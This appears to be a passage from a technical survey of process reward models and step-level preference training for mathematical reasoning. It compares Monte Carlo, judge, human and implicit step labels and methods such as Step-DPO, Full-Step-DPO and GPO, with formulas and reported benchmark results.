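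*FaithSieve* (2026), a study of proof checking, reports two scores: binary accuracy (deciding whether a whole solution is sound) and exact accuracy (finding the faulty step). Asking for a verdict on every step raised exact accuracy to 62.8 for Gemini and 75.7 for GPT-5, but lowered it for several weaker models. GPT-5's binary accuracy from the same verdicts was 89.5, so it often recognised that a solution was faulty without finding the right step, which is why the study reports the two scores separately.

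More reasoning helped judges more than repeated votes did. When gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, moved from low to high reasoning effort, its score for judging individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. Majority votes over up to 16 low-effort attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference, perhaps because the attempts made the same mistakes. Gemini was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been subtle.

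Reasoning helps a judge less when it doesn't know the relevant mathematics. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tests an agent that treats every step as unproven until it can justify it. Some false proofs in the tests make incorrect mathematics that the model doesn't know look rigorous, and the paper warns that such proofs can easily deceive language models.

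### Monte Carlo step labels

Monte Carlo labeling uses an answer key instead of a judge. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They cut a solution off after the step, have a model called the completer write N continuations, and check the final answers. A hard label marks the step correct if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer. A soft label is the fraction of continuations that do.

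To build their dataset, Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per training problem from each of two models and removed duplicates. This left about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model, generated eight continuations from each step. If the solutions averaged six steps, that is about 21 million continuations. They still consider this much cheaper than human labelling.

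Binary search can reduce the number of tests needed to find the first error. In the flawed pencil response, some rollouts from the end of step 3 should succeed, so the error must come later. If all rollouts from step 5 fail, and all rollouts from step 4 also fail, step 4 is the first error. This takes three tests instead of six. Liu and colleagues describe OmegaPRM, a method that searches this way. Binary search saves more tests on longer solutions, but one misleading test can send it to the wrong half.

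Misleading tests are common on hard problems. Let p be the chance that a rollout succeeds after a correct step, and q the chance that it succeeds after a wrong one. With hard labels,

P(correct step marked wrong) = (1 − p)^N

P(wrong step marked correct) = 1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose p is 20% and q is 5%:

| Rollouts per step | Correct step marked wrong | Wrong step marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 19% |
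| 8 | 17% | 34% |
| 16 | 3% | 56% |
| 32 | 0.1% | 81% |

If a step is marked correct when any rollout from it reaches the right answer, more rollouts mean that fewer correct steps are marked wrong but more wrong steps are marked correct. Mistakes also accumulate over a solution. Suppose a solution has five correct steps in a row, and each rollout from them has a 20% chance of reaching the right answer. With eight rollouts per step, at least one of the five will be marked wrong 60% of the time. This is a pessimistic case, because in practice the chance of success usually rises as a solution nears its end.

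Requiring more than one success does not reliably separate correct steps from wrong ones, because a wrong step on an easy problem can have a higher chance of success than a correct step on a hard one. For example, a correct step on an Olympiad problem may lead to the right answer 20% of the time, while a slip on an easy problem may do so 60% of the time because the model usually corrects it. No single threshold labels both correctly, and soft labels would tend to score the slip above the correct step. With eight rollouts, an estimate of a 20% chance also has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

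Wang's team compared their labels with human labels on 160 GSM8K steps. Hard labels were right 86% of the time with four rollouts, but accuracy fell with more rollouts. The team attributed the drop to wrong steps passing as correct, which is the pattern the formulas predict. The 86% probably overstates the quality of the labels on MATH, because it came from LLaMA2-70B, a much larger completer than the one used to build the dataset, and because GSM8K is the easiest of the usual problem sets.

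### A correct step or a model that can still succeed

Even with unlimited rollouts, a Monte Carlo label would measure how often the completer reaches the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. A stronger completer should fail less often after correct steps, but it will probably also recover from more wrong ones. Changing the completer can therefore change the label of the same step.

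The difference is clearest in solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested several reward models on 259 such solutions from the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench. A model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels found the error in 1.2% of them, while the same base model trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%.

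The best way to combine step scores also depends on what the labels measure. For models trained on human or judge labels, Zhang's team chose better solutions by multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest one. For models trained on Monte Carlo labels, using the last step's score worked better. This makes sense because the chance of success at the last step already reflects everything before it.

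### The Qwen team's comparison

The same paper, from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, compares Monte Carlo, judge and human labels by training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each. In the table, best-of-8 accuracy is how often the reward model's pick from eight responses has the right final answer, averaged over seven sets of problems.

| Labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | F1 on GSM8K alone | Best-of-8 accuracy |
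|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 65.9% |
| Judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 65.3% |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 64.9% |

The two middle rows are the most direct comparison, because they use the same problems and responses. Judge labels were better overall, but Monte Carlo labels were clearly better on GSM8K. The GSM8K result fits the noise calculation, since a capable model rarely fails eight times in a row after a correct step in grade-school arithmetic. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on Monte Carlo labels accepted only 41% of the error-free solutions, while the model trained on judge labels accepted 97%.

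PRM800K, which has human labels, produced the best results on the two Olympiad-level sets, despite having fewer samples and covering only MATH problems. This advantage is harder to interpret because its solutions also come from a different model, and Lightman's team deliberately selected convincing mistakes. Part of the gain may come from that selection. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores only 61.2 on ProcessBench itself, so a stronger judge might well match the human labels.

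Best-of-8 accuracy ranks the four models in almost the opposite order, but the differences are small and none of the models beat a majority vote among the eight responses, which was right 66.2% of the time. This test checks only the final answer, so a reward model can lose points for rejecting a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. In an earlier study that also checked only final answers, Wang's team found that reward models trained on Math-Shepherd labels picked better answers to MATH problems than those trained on PRM800K. They attributed this to their dataset being larger and more closely matched to the models being tested, but the result doesn't show that their labels locate errors better.

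Zhang and colleagues then combined the two sources, keeping a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels put the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data, and a model trained on it did as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels. With a larger dataset, the method produced reward models that scored 73.5 and 78.3. The second was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the model that did so badly on Hard2Verify. The filter probably removes many of the hardest solutions, because the two methods are most likely to disagree on those.

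Hard and soft labels performed about equally well before this filtering, but hard labels were much better afterwards. The team also tried requiring between one and seven successes out of eight, and results worsened as the requirement rose. In their data, marking correct steps as wrong apparently hurt more than marking wrong steps as correct.

### Implicit rewards and PRIME

The simplest way to get step labels from outcomes is to copy the outcome to every step. In the flawed pencil response, this would mark three correct steps as wrong. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) cites FreePRM as a method that starts from such pseudo-labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low ProcessBench score for a model trained on pseudo-labels and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for finding errors.

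Implicit process rewards instead divide a learned outcome score among the tokens. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) writes the score of a response as the log-ratio of two language models, as in DPO, and trains it on outcome labels. One version of the objective predicts

P(response y is correct) = σ( β log [π_φ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] )

where π_φ is the reward model and π_ref is a fixed reference model. The logarithm is a sum over tokens, so adding up the terms within a step gives that step a score. If outcome training lowers the probability of the mistaken "8" from 20% to 8%, that token contributes β · ln(0.4), or −0.92β. If "72" stays at 99%, it contributes nothing.

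PRIME, short for "process reinforcement through implicit rewards", uses these scores in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the language model writes several responses to each prompt, a checker supplies outcome labels, and the reward model trains on that same batch. Each token's advantage combines the implicit rewards with the outcome reward. The outcome part compares a response's reward with the average of the others in its group. If three pencil responses are right and one is wrong, the wrong one gets 0 − 1 = −1 and each right one gets 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. The implicit part distinguishes between tokens within a response. PRIME needs no step labels or extra rollouts, and updating the reward model keeps it fitted to what the language model currently writes.

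However, these scores are poor at locating errors. The PRIME team's two released reward models scored 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench in the Qwen team's tests. The same two models scored 34.5 and 46.6 in the 2026 comparison, perhaps because scores were converted into verdicts differently. In that comparison, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 41.5 after being trained with the implicit method on 197,000 outcome-labelled solutions. Without this training, it scored 63.8 when asked to find the error.

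One reason is that many ways of dividing a score among the steps predict the same outcomes. Adding Math-Shepherd step labels to the training data didn't improve the implicit reward model either. Those labels also come from outcomes, so they may have added little that the model had not already learned.

### TIPS

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* introduced TIPS, short for "thinking-induced process supervision", in September 2026. TIPS also trains only on outcome labels, but the model has to reason in writing before it judges. After reading a problem and a solution and reasoning about them, the model labels every step, then predicts whether the final answer is right. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO applies the resulting advantage to the whole response, including the step labels, which nobody checks. If careful checking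 leads to better predictions, training makes it more common.

Training on 3,200 solutions to MATH problems raised the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 63.8 to 77.7 and that of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version trained to reason at length, from 60.3 to 85.2. The second score is higher than those of GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus when prompted to act as judges. Two annotators checked the output of the Qwen3-4B-Instruct version on 60 solutions. It located the first error correctly in 47 and explained it correctly in 38 of those.

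Two control experiments help explain the gain. When the Instruct model had to label without thinking first, training improved its ProcessBench score by only 0.7 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning on solving problems left its score at 62.8, so practice at mathematics was not enough. Training on 3,200 examples is unlikely to have taught a model much new mathematics. Before training, the Thinking model scored only 52.1 on grade-school problems, worse than the Instruct model, though it was much better at solving competition problems. TIPS may largely have taught it to apply an ability it already had.

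The theoretical argument for TIPS is the information bound from the previous section, which came to 0.53 bits in the example with predictions that were 90% accurate. It weakens in several situations:

- **Shortcuts.** If the model can already predict the outcome with 90% accuracy before thinking, its initial uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47 and the bound to zero.
- **Inaccurate predictions.** If training leaves the model only 75% accurate, the bound falls to 0.19 bits.
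- **Loose coupling.** If correct steps and correct outcomes often come apart, even perfect step labels leave much uncertainty about the outcome, which lowers the bound.

The ProcessBench counts show roughly how closely wrong steps and final answers are linked in mathematics. In each problem set, half of the solutions have a right final answer. Knowing whether a solution contains a wrong step leaves an average uncertainty about the outcome of 0.11 bits on GSM8K, 0.37 on MATH and 0.70 on Omni-MATH. Subtracting these from 0.53 gives a guarantee of 0.42 bits for GSM8K, 0.16 for MATH and none for Omni-MATH. Knowing which step is wrong could reduce the uncertainty somewhat. The Thinking model still improved from 59.4 to 80.0 on Omni-MATH, so what it learned from MATH problems transferred to a set where the bound may guarantee nothing.

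Coupling is even looser in agent tasks, such as looking up information with tools, where a failure may come from an action the agent didn't take. In these tasks, average accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points across three models.

The bound also doesn't ensure that a model can turn information in its reasoning into correct step labels. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to recognise failed solutions without checking their steps properly. A version previously trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 did not decline in this way. The researchers recommend stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses start to get shorter, because both can be measured without step labels.

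### Where a step begins and ends

All four sources depend on how the solution is divided into steps. Lightman's team made this division easier by training their model to put each step on a new line. Zheng's team started from paragraph breaks, but some models started a new paragraph after every short remark, while others put several deductions in one paragraph. The team therefore had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct redivide every solution. It altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the team discarded solutions whose final answer changed.

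Step labels and scores depend on how a response is divided. If steps 4 to 6 of the flawed pencil response were merged into one step, a first-error label would cover the miscalculation and two valid subtractions. If every line were split in two, "20% of 45 is" could become a step that is neither right nor wrong. More steps also require more rollouts for Monte Carlo labels. If a reward model gives every correct step a 95% chance of being correct, multiplying the scores gives 0.74 for a six-step solution and 0.54 for the same text split into twelve steps.

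Liu and colleagues describe alternatives that merge neighbouring steps, one that gives every token a value, and another, ASPRM, that chooses step boundaries from the model's own confidence. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has a model rewrite a proof as separate modules, checks each one, and maps the results back to the original steps. None of these methods removes the trade-off between locating errors precisely and keeping each step complete enough to judge.

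Errors that a response later corrects are also hard to label. Suppose a response gives the discount as 8 dollars, changes it to 9 in the next paragraph, and finishes correctly. An annotator looking for the earliest incorrect statement would mark the 8. *FaithSieve* defines the first error in a proof as the earliest step that makes the proof unreliable, and the corrected slip might not count under that definition.

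### Labels after the first error

Many datasets leave the steps after the first mistake unlabelled, so nobody has to decide how to label steps that inherit it. Zhang's team removed every step after the first one from which no rollout succeeded, to avoid confusing the reward model. Stopping at the first mistake also saves annotators' time, but the model then isn't trained on steps that follow a mistake, although it will have to score them in use.

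Hard2Verify labels every step and counts any step derived from a mistake as wrong, and the TIPS prompt uses the same rule. A reward model trained on such labels has to take earlier errors into account, because a step like "45 − 8 = 37" is correct arithmetic and is wrong only if one of its numbers comes from an earlier mistake. Monte Carlo labeling would usually mark that step wrong too, but because few rollouts continuing from it would reach the correct answer.

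The choice of rule can change the reported accuracy of the same solutions. In the flawed pencil response, three of the four steps labelled under PRM800K's rule are correct (75%), compared with three of six under Hard2Verify's rule (50%). Under the strict rule, an early mistake can lead to a long run of negative labels. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right on Hard2Verify, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

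## Training on preferences between single reasoning steps

Once someone has located the first error in a solution, the simplest way to use that label is to apply DPO to single steps instead of complete solutions. The model learns to prefer one next step to another, given the same correct steps before it.

### Step-DPO

The best-known version comes from Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*. They build each training pair in three stages:

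1. The model solves problems with known answers in numbered steps, and the researchers keep the solutions that end in a wrong answer.
2. A person or GPT-4 reads each of these solutions from the beginning and records the position of the first wrong step.
3. The model writes several new continuations from just before that step, and the researchers take a correct next step from one of them.

For the flawed pencil response, the prompt would be the problem followed by steps 1 to 3. The preferred text would be "20% of 45 is 9 dollars off" and the rejected text "20% of 45 is 8 dollars off". With h for the shared steps, and s⁺ and s⁻ for the preferred and rejected next steps, the loss is

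Step-DPO loss = −log σ( β log [π(s⁺|x, h) / π_ref(s⁺|x, h)] − β log [π(s⁻|x, h) / π_ref(s⁻|x, h)] )

This is the ordinary DPO loss with h moved into the prompt and everything after the compared step removed.

Lai and colleagues argue that most wrong solutions start correctly, so rejecting a complete solution also penalizes its correct steps. DPO does this only when the two solutions word those steps differently, as its gradient shows. In the pencil pair, the only effect of training on single steps is that steps 5 and 6 are no longer penalized.

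The dataset has about 10,000 pairs. Training models with more than 30 billion parameters took four passes through it in batches of 128, or only about 310 updates. Models with more than 70 billion parameters gained about 3 points on the MATH test set, and the best of them, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, reached 70.8%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one 72-billion-parameter model went from one correct answer to three, while another went from five to four.

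One example of an error that this training can correct comes from a problem about how many whole numbers t have a square root between 2 and 3.5. Before training, Qwen2-72B-Instruct correctly derived 4 < t < 12.25 and listed the numbers from 5 to 12. It then dropped 12 on the grounds that 12 is not strictly less than 12.25, and answered 7. After training, it kept 12 and answered 8.

The researchers compared Step-DPO with DPO by training two models with each method, using 5,000 preference pairs for each. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH rose from 54.8% to 55.0% with DPO and to 55.8% with Step-DPO. The 72-billion-parameter model's score rose from 61.7% to 62.5% with DPO and to 64.1% with Step-DPO.

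The MATH test set has 5,000 problems. If exactly one of two models is right on 15% of them, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.55 points. The smaller model's 0.8-point advantage over DPO could therefore be chance, but the larger model's 1.6-point advantage probably isn't. Both comparisons use equal numbers of step pairs and whole-solution pairs, but the step pairs require a person or GPT-4 to find the error, in addition to the answer key that whole-solution pairs need. The 1.6 points therefore combine the effects of this extra information and of placing the training signal more precisely.

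### Who should write the better step

Lai and colleagues also tried having GPT-4 correct the wrong step. Training on GPT-4's corrections raised the smaller model's MATH accuracy from 54.8% to 55.1%, while training on the model's own replacements raised it to 55.8%. They attribute the difference to GPT-4's text being unlike the model's own. Plausibly, the model can lower its loss by picking up GPT-4's phrasing without getting better at mathematics.

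A difference of 0.7 points on one model is weak evidence, but Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, found something similar in ordinary supervised training. They trained a model on one correct solution per problem, written either by a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model or by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Accuracy was more than 1 point higher with the smaller model's solutions. These solutions were also more probable under the base model before training, which fits the explanation that familiar text is easier to learn from.

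### The first pit

Setlur and colleagues mainly asked how much a model can learn from its own wrong solutions. They used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions. They fine-tuned two open models, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B, on these problems and solutions, then had the fine-tuned models generate their own solutions. A program sorted the generated solutions by their final answers.

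The researchers used rollouts, without anyone marking steps, to find the "first pit", the first step after which the model can no longer be expected to reach the right answer. They took eight wrong solutions to each problem, estimated the Q-value of every step, and cut each solution off after the first step with the lowest estimate. The rejected text is the solution up to and including the pit, and the preferred text is a complete correct solution to the same problem. In the pencil example, if every rollout from the end of step 4 failed, the rejected text would be steps 1 to 4 of the flawed response and the preferred text would be all six steps of the correct one.

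The estimates are generous. The researchers count a step as successful if at least one of five continuations reaches the right answer, so a step from which 20% of continuations succeed has a Q-value of

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

Like a hard Monte Carlo label, this rule doesn't fully penalize errors that the model can repair, but it reduces noise in the estimates by pushing the values of most sound steps towards 1.

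Standard DPO, which paired complete right and wrong solutions, did not beat supervised fine-tuning, and adding more problems didn't help. Adjusting β did not fully prevent accuracy from getting worse. Pairing the right and wrong solutions that differed by the most edits helped somewhat. Pairs built from the first pit did better than either, and accuracy kept improving with more problems. Setlur and colleagues liken the gain to having eight times as much synthetic data for supervised training.

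That multiple needs some context. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions was already worth a factor of two, so the wrong solutions contributed the remaining factor of four. More data also reduces errors slowly in this setting. With D problems, the error rate under supervised training fell roughly as D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on MATH. Eight times as much data therefore multiplies the error rate by

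8^(−0.15) = 0.73 on GSM8K

8^(−0.05) = 0.90 on MATH

An error rate of 60% on MATH would fall to 54%. That is a worthwhile gain, though smaller than "eight times" suggests.

The method also uses many more outcome checks than standard DPO, though all the information they provide comes from the answer key. If eight wrong solutions have six steps each and every step gets five rollouts, the program checks 240 extra answers per problem.

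### Bad steps in correct solutions

Setlur and colleagues also looked for bad steps in solutions that reach the right answer. In one problem, Betty has half the money for a 100-dollar wallet and gets 15 dollars from her parents and 30 from her grandparents. The model's solution gives the total she needs as "100 × 2 = 200", never uses that result, and correctly concludes that she needs 5 dollars more. Supervised training on this solution would also teach the model to write the useless line.

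To measure the harm, the researchers inserted such steps into correct solutions. Training a model on these solutions made it perform worse. Training on first-pit pairs that included the damaged model's wrong solutions then raised accuracy by more than 6 points. In another experiment, on MATH, they also cut correct solutions off at their first low-value step and used the truncated solutions as rejected texts. This lowered the error rate at every data size they tried.

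### Why step pairs resemble reinforcement learning

Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on ideal step pairs has the same best solution as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. In that method, a model imitates its own earlier steps but gives more weight to those that improve its chance of success. It maximises the average, over solutions from the reference model, of

Σ_t exp(A_t / β) · log π(s_t | x, s_<t)

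where A_t is the advantage of step t, the change it makes in the chance of success.

The proof starts from the result behind DPO that the best model is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Suppose that both texts in a pair are single steps after the same beginning h, and that a judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the advantage as the reward. The best model then satisfies

π(s | x, h) ∝ π_ref(s | x, h) · exp(A(s) / β)

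Weighted imitation leads to the same formula. The reference model generates step s with probability π_ref(s | x, h), and each occurrence has weight exp(A(s)/β). The model that best fits these weighted examples reproduces their weighted frequencies.

Suppose that after step 3 of the pencil problem, the model writes "9 dollars off" 80% of the time and "8 dollars off" 20% of the time. The chance of success is 95% after the first and 5% after the second, so it is 77% before the choice. The advantages are therefore 0.18 and −0.72. With β = 0.4, the weights are 1.57 and 0.17, and the probability of "9 dollars off" rises from 80% to 97%. If all the possible steps have the same advantage, their probabilities stay the same, so training mainly changes the choices that affect the result.

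The experiments on GSM8K and MATH do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. The preferred text is a complete solution that may begin differently from the rejected one, so training can still penalize the correct steps before the pit somewhat. The theorem also assumes a judge who sometimes prefers the worse step. When two advantages differ by 0.9, the judge should prefer the better step only 71% of the time, but in the experiments' pairs the text with the pit is always the rejected one. The theorem is a good explanation of why step pairs might work, but it doesn't guarantee the measured gains.

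The researchers used a toy problem where they could sample the pairs that the theorem requires. The model sees a star-shaped network and has to write the path between the centre and the end of one arm. The only hard choice is the node next to the centre, since the rest of the path can be copied from the input. Step pairs sharply improved performance on new networks when training started from a model with little supervised training or one whose supervised training had stopped at the best validation score. They did not help a model that had trained for too long, because it had memorised its training examples. Its rollouts already succeeded, so the estimated advantages no longer singled out the hard choice. Any method that finds errors from a model's own rollouts could fail in this way on problems the model has memorised.

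### Full-Step-DPO

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that Step-DPO ignores every step except the first wrong one and relies on people or GPT-4 to find it. Their method compares complete solutions but gives each step its own weight in the gradient. If a process reward model gives step t a score r_t between 0 and 1, the weights are

preferred solution: α_t = exp(γ r_t) / Σ_j exp(γ r_j)

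rejected solution: α_t = exp(−γ r_t) / Σ_j exp(−γ r_j)

High-scoring steps in the preferred solution and low-scoring steps in the rejected one get more weight. A larger γ makes the weights more uneven.

The process reward model learns from outcome labels alone. The researchers sample 32 solutions to each problem and copy each solution's outcome label to all of its steps, including any correct steps in a failed solution. These labels are still useful because the same opening steps also appear in solutions that end correctly. A model trained on the conflicting labels does best by predicting the fraction of solutions with a given opening that succeed, which is also what a soft Monte Carlo label estimates. In effect, the rest of each solution serves as a single rollout, and the noise averages out over many solutions.

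Xu and colleagues tested this by varying the number of rollouts per step. When they used each resulting reward model to choose the best of 15 answers, accuracy varied by only about 1 point. Preparing the labels took 8.5 hours of GPU time with one rollout per step, and substantially longer with more. However, choosing among complete answers is easier than locating an error, and models trained on copied outcome labels have done poorly at locating errors.

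Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Full-Step-DPO raised accuracy by 1.5 to 2.4 points on MATH and by 1.0 to 3.7 points on GSM8K. It beat Step-DPO in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.2 points.

The comparison with DPO is much less informative. DPO reduced the MATH accuracy of Qwen2-7B-SFT from 53.9% to 20.0% and its GSM8K accuracy from 88.3% to 27.3%, whereas Lai and colleagues had found that DPO slightly improved the same model. Such a large drop suggests that something went wrong in this run, so the gap between the two methods is weak evidence about the value of step weights.

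The weights are also nearly equal. Xu and colleagues set γ to 0.5, so no step can have more than e^0.5, or 1.65, times the weight of another step in the same solution. Suppose the scores for the flawed pencil response are 0.9 for steps 1 to 3, 0.2 for step 4 and 0.1 for steps 5 and 6. The first three steps would each get 14% of the weight, step 4 would get 19%, and the last two would get 20% each, compared with 17% per step under equal weighting. Most of the blame would still fall on steps other than the miscalculation.

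Other features of the method may matter more. Full-Step-DPO makes the step weights in each solution add up to 1, whereas ordinary DPO gives every step a weight of 1, so Full-Step-DPO also prevents longer solutions from getting more total weight. It trains on up to 16 pairs of complete solutions per problem, selected with the process reward model, while Step-DPO's public dataset has only about 10,000 pairs of single steps. The reward model is itself built from Qwen2-7B-SFT, which is much better at mathematics than two of the four models. Those two gained the most, which could partly be because the reward model was built from a stronger model.

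Full-Step-DPO did better than Step-DPO without using GPT-4's step labels, so a gain of this size does not require new step annotation. It is less clear that placing credit more precisely produced the gain. The most relevant test varied γ for one model, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, and kept the rest of the method the same. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate γ, which suggests that somewhat uneven weights help.

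### How well Step-DPO's gains hold up

Xu and colleagues also tested Step-DPO independently. They evaluated two of the released models with the official script and trained two more with the public code and data. On MATH, three models improved by 0.7 to 1.2 points and one lost 0.8. On two harder collections, one from the 2023 Chinese university entrance exam and one from undergraduate science courses, accuracy fell in five of eight cases, rose in two and stayed the same in one. These collections have only 385 and 272 problems, so most of the changes could be due to chance. Still, the results provide no evidence that the gains carry over to unfamiliar problems.

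The two newly trained models may have been at a disadvantage because they learned from steps that other models had written. Lai and colleagues found that such steps are less effective.

### Restarting from a critical step

Step information can also be used to choose where in a solution the model starts generating continuations for training. *GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) runs four rollouts from the end of each step and picks the step with the highest advantage, which it calls the critical step. The model then writes new continuations from there, which can be used for PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, or to form DPO pairs of a right and a wrong continuation. The continuations run to the final answer, so the method chooses where the training signal begins but does not locate later errors.

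GPO's critical step is the one that seems to help most, not the first error. In the flawed pencil response, step 4 lowers the chance of success, so GPO would instead choose one of steps 1 to 3. If it chose step 3, the model would next have to work out the discount, which is what it needs to practise. But with four rollouts, the estimated chance of success can change only in jumps of 25 percentage points, so the choice between three routine steps would be largely luck. More rollouts generally improved the results, up to about 12 per step.

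The main experiments trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, with five methods and tested it on seven benchmarks. GPO improved the average score over three runs in all 35 combinations of method and benchmark. On a 500-problem version of MATH, it raised the accuracy of PPO from 79.6% to 87.8% and that of DPO from 82.4% to 86.8%. The other three methods gained 1.8 to 3.0 points. The gains on AIME amount to one or two problems out of 30, although they look large as percentages.

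To test whether the choice of step mattered, Yu and colleagues also restarted from random steps. With PPO on MATH, random restarts reached 79.9%, hardly better than ordinary PPO, while restarts from critical steps reached 87.9%. Both versions used the same model, problems and answer key, and neither had help from a stronger model, so this is good evidence that the choice of step matters. However, the extra rollouts make PPO training take about 1.9 times as long.

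It is less clear what the model learned. The runs had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and reasoning models often write more than that on hard problems. If many solutions were cut off at the limit, part of the gain could come from learning to finish sooner. Random restarts had the same limit, so the 8-point difference would remain, but its explanation would change.

Yu and colleagues also asked 50 students to identify the most critical step in five wrong solutions. For each solution, the students chose from four steps, one picked by GPO and three chosen at random. Depending on the problem, between 44% and 88% chose GPO's step, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The 44% came from a problem that says it was 1 September a week ago and asks for the date 24 hours later. In the step that GPO picked, the model works out that today is 8 September and then decides that this doesn't matter, so a single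 step can contain both the key insight and the mistake.

Very small steps may not be necessary. For a set of questions whose solutions were about 190 lines long, GPO treated every 15 lines as one step. It still scored 36.0% on 200 test questions, compared with 29.0% for ordinary DPO.

### Other ways to choose and weight steps

*CPL* (2024) criticises methods that look only for the first error for exploring too few of the possible solutions. It also points out that some pairs of steps differ far more in advantage than others. Ordinary Step-DPO does not account for these differences, so *CPL* adds the estimated advantages to the DPO loss. A choice that changes the chance of success from 5% to 95% can then affect training differently from one that changes it from 70% to 75%.

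*MDPO* (Lin, 2025) trains on three kinds of preference pairs together, 30,000 in total. Some pairs compare complete solutions, others compare continuations from the point before a step that seems to raise the failure rate, and the rest target miscalculations that GPT-4 finds and corrects. Qwen2-7B-Instruct improved from 54.2% to 56.5% on MATH with this method, compared with 54.6% for DPO and 55.1% for Step-DPO.

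The test for a harmful step is probably quite noisy. If the model writes eight continuations from each point and its true failure rate is always 50%, the measured failure rate will still rise after about 40% of the steps by chance. This noise has a limited effect because each pair still contrasts a continuation that reaches the right final answer with one that reaches a wrong answer. The larger problem is that Lin also changes the loss. The new loss uses the average log-probability per token, drops the reference model and requires a minimum margin between the two texts. The 1.4-point advantage over Step-DPO therefore can't be attributed to the mixture of pair sizes alone.

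*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes Step-DPO as a baseline, but samples one chain of reasoning per problem and labels the steps with a Math-Shepherd-style process reward model instead of GPT-4. That reward model learns from only 3,600 chains and rates a step by whether completions sampled from that step reach the right answer. A weak result for this baseline could come from noisy labels as much as from a problem with training on steps.

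Researchers have extended step pairs to agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. Liu and colleagues describe CausalFlow, which looks for the step that caused a failure by changing individual steps in the attempt. It then checks a corrected version of that step and pairs it with the original. This resembles Step-DPO, except that CausalFlow locates the error by changing steps rather than by reading the solution.

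### Which comparisons are fair

| Source | Method and model | Source of step information | Baseline | Benchmark | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Step-DPO, Qwen2-7B-SFT | people or GPT-4 | DPO | MATH | 0.8 points |
| Lai and colleagues | Step-DPO, Qwen2-72B-SFT | people or GPT-4 | DPO | MATH | 1.6 points |
| Setlur and colleagues | first-pit pairs, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B | rollouts and answer key | supervised training | GSM8K and MATH | similar to 8 times the data |
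| Xu and colleagues | Step-DPO, four models | GPT-4 | model before preference training | MATH | −0.8 to 1.2 points |
| Xu and colleagues | Full-Step-DPO, same four models | outcome labels | Step-DPO | MATH | 0.3 to 3.2 points |
| Yu and colleagues | GPO with PPO, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | rollouts and answer key | PPO with random restarts | MATH | 8.0 points |
| Yu and colleagues | GPO with DPO, same model | rollouts and answer key | DPO | MATH | 4.4 points |
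| Lin | MDPO, Qwen2-7B-Instruct | rollouts, answer key and GPT-4 | Step-DPO | MATH | 1.4 points |

Step-DPO's effect is fairly consistent in size. Three papers found that it raised the MATH accuracy of Qwen2 models with 7 billion parameters by 0.9 or 1.0 points over the starting model. Its advantage over a working DPO baseline was smaller, at 0.5 to 0.8 points. The advantage was clearly larger only in the experiment with the 72-billion-parameter model.

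GPO's comparison of critical and random restarts comes closest to isolating the effect of where training starts. It keeps the data and starting model the same and uses no outside teacher, but it does not match total compute, so random restarts with nearly twice the training time would be a useful additional baseline. The γ test in Full-Step-DPO has the same controls and also matches compute, but it covers only one model and changes the weights slightly.

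Setlur and colleagues compare standard DPO with first-pit pairs on the same models and synthetic problems, but the first-pit method uses many more rollouts and so gets many more outcome checks. Lai and colleagues match the number of pairs, but Step-DPO gets outside help in finding errors. Xu and colleagues reverse that advantage by removing the GPT-4 labels, but they also change the number of pairs, the selection of solutions and the loss.

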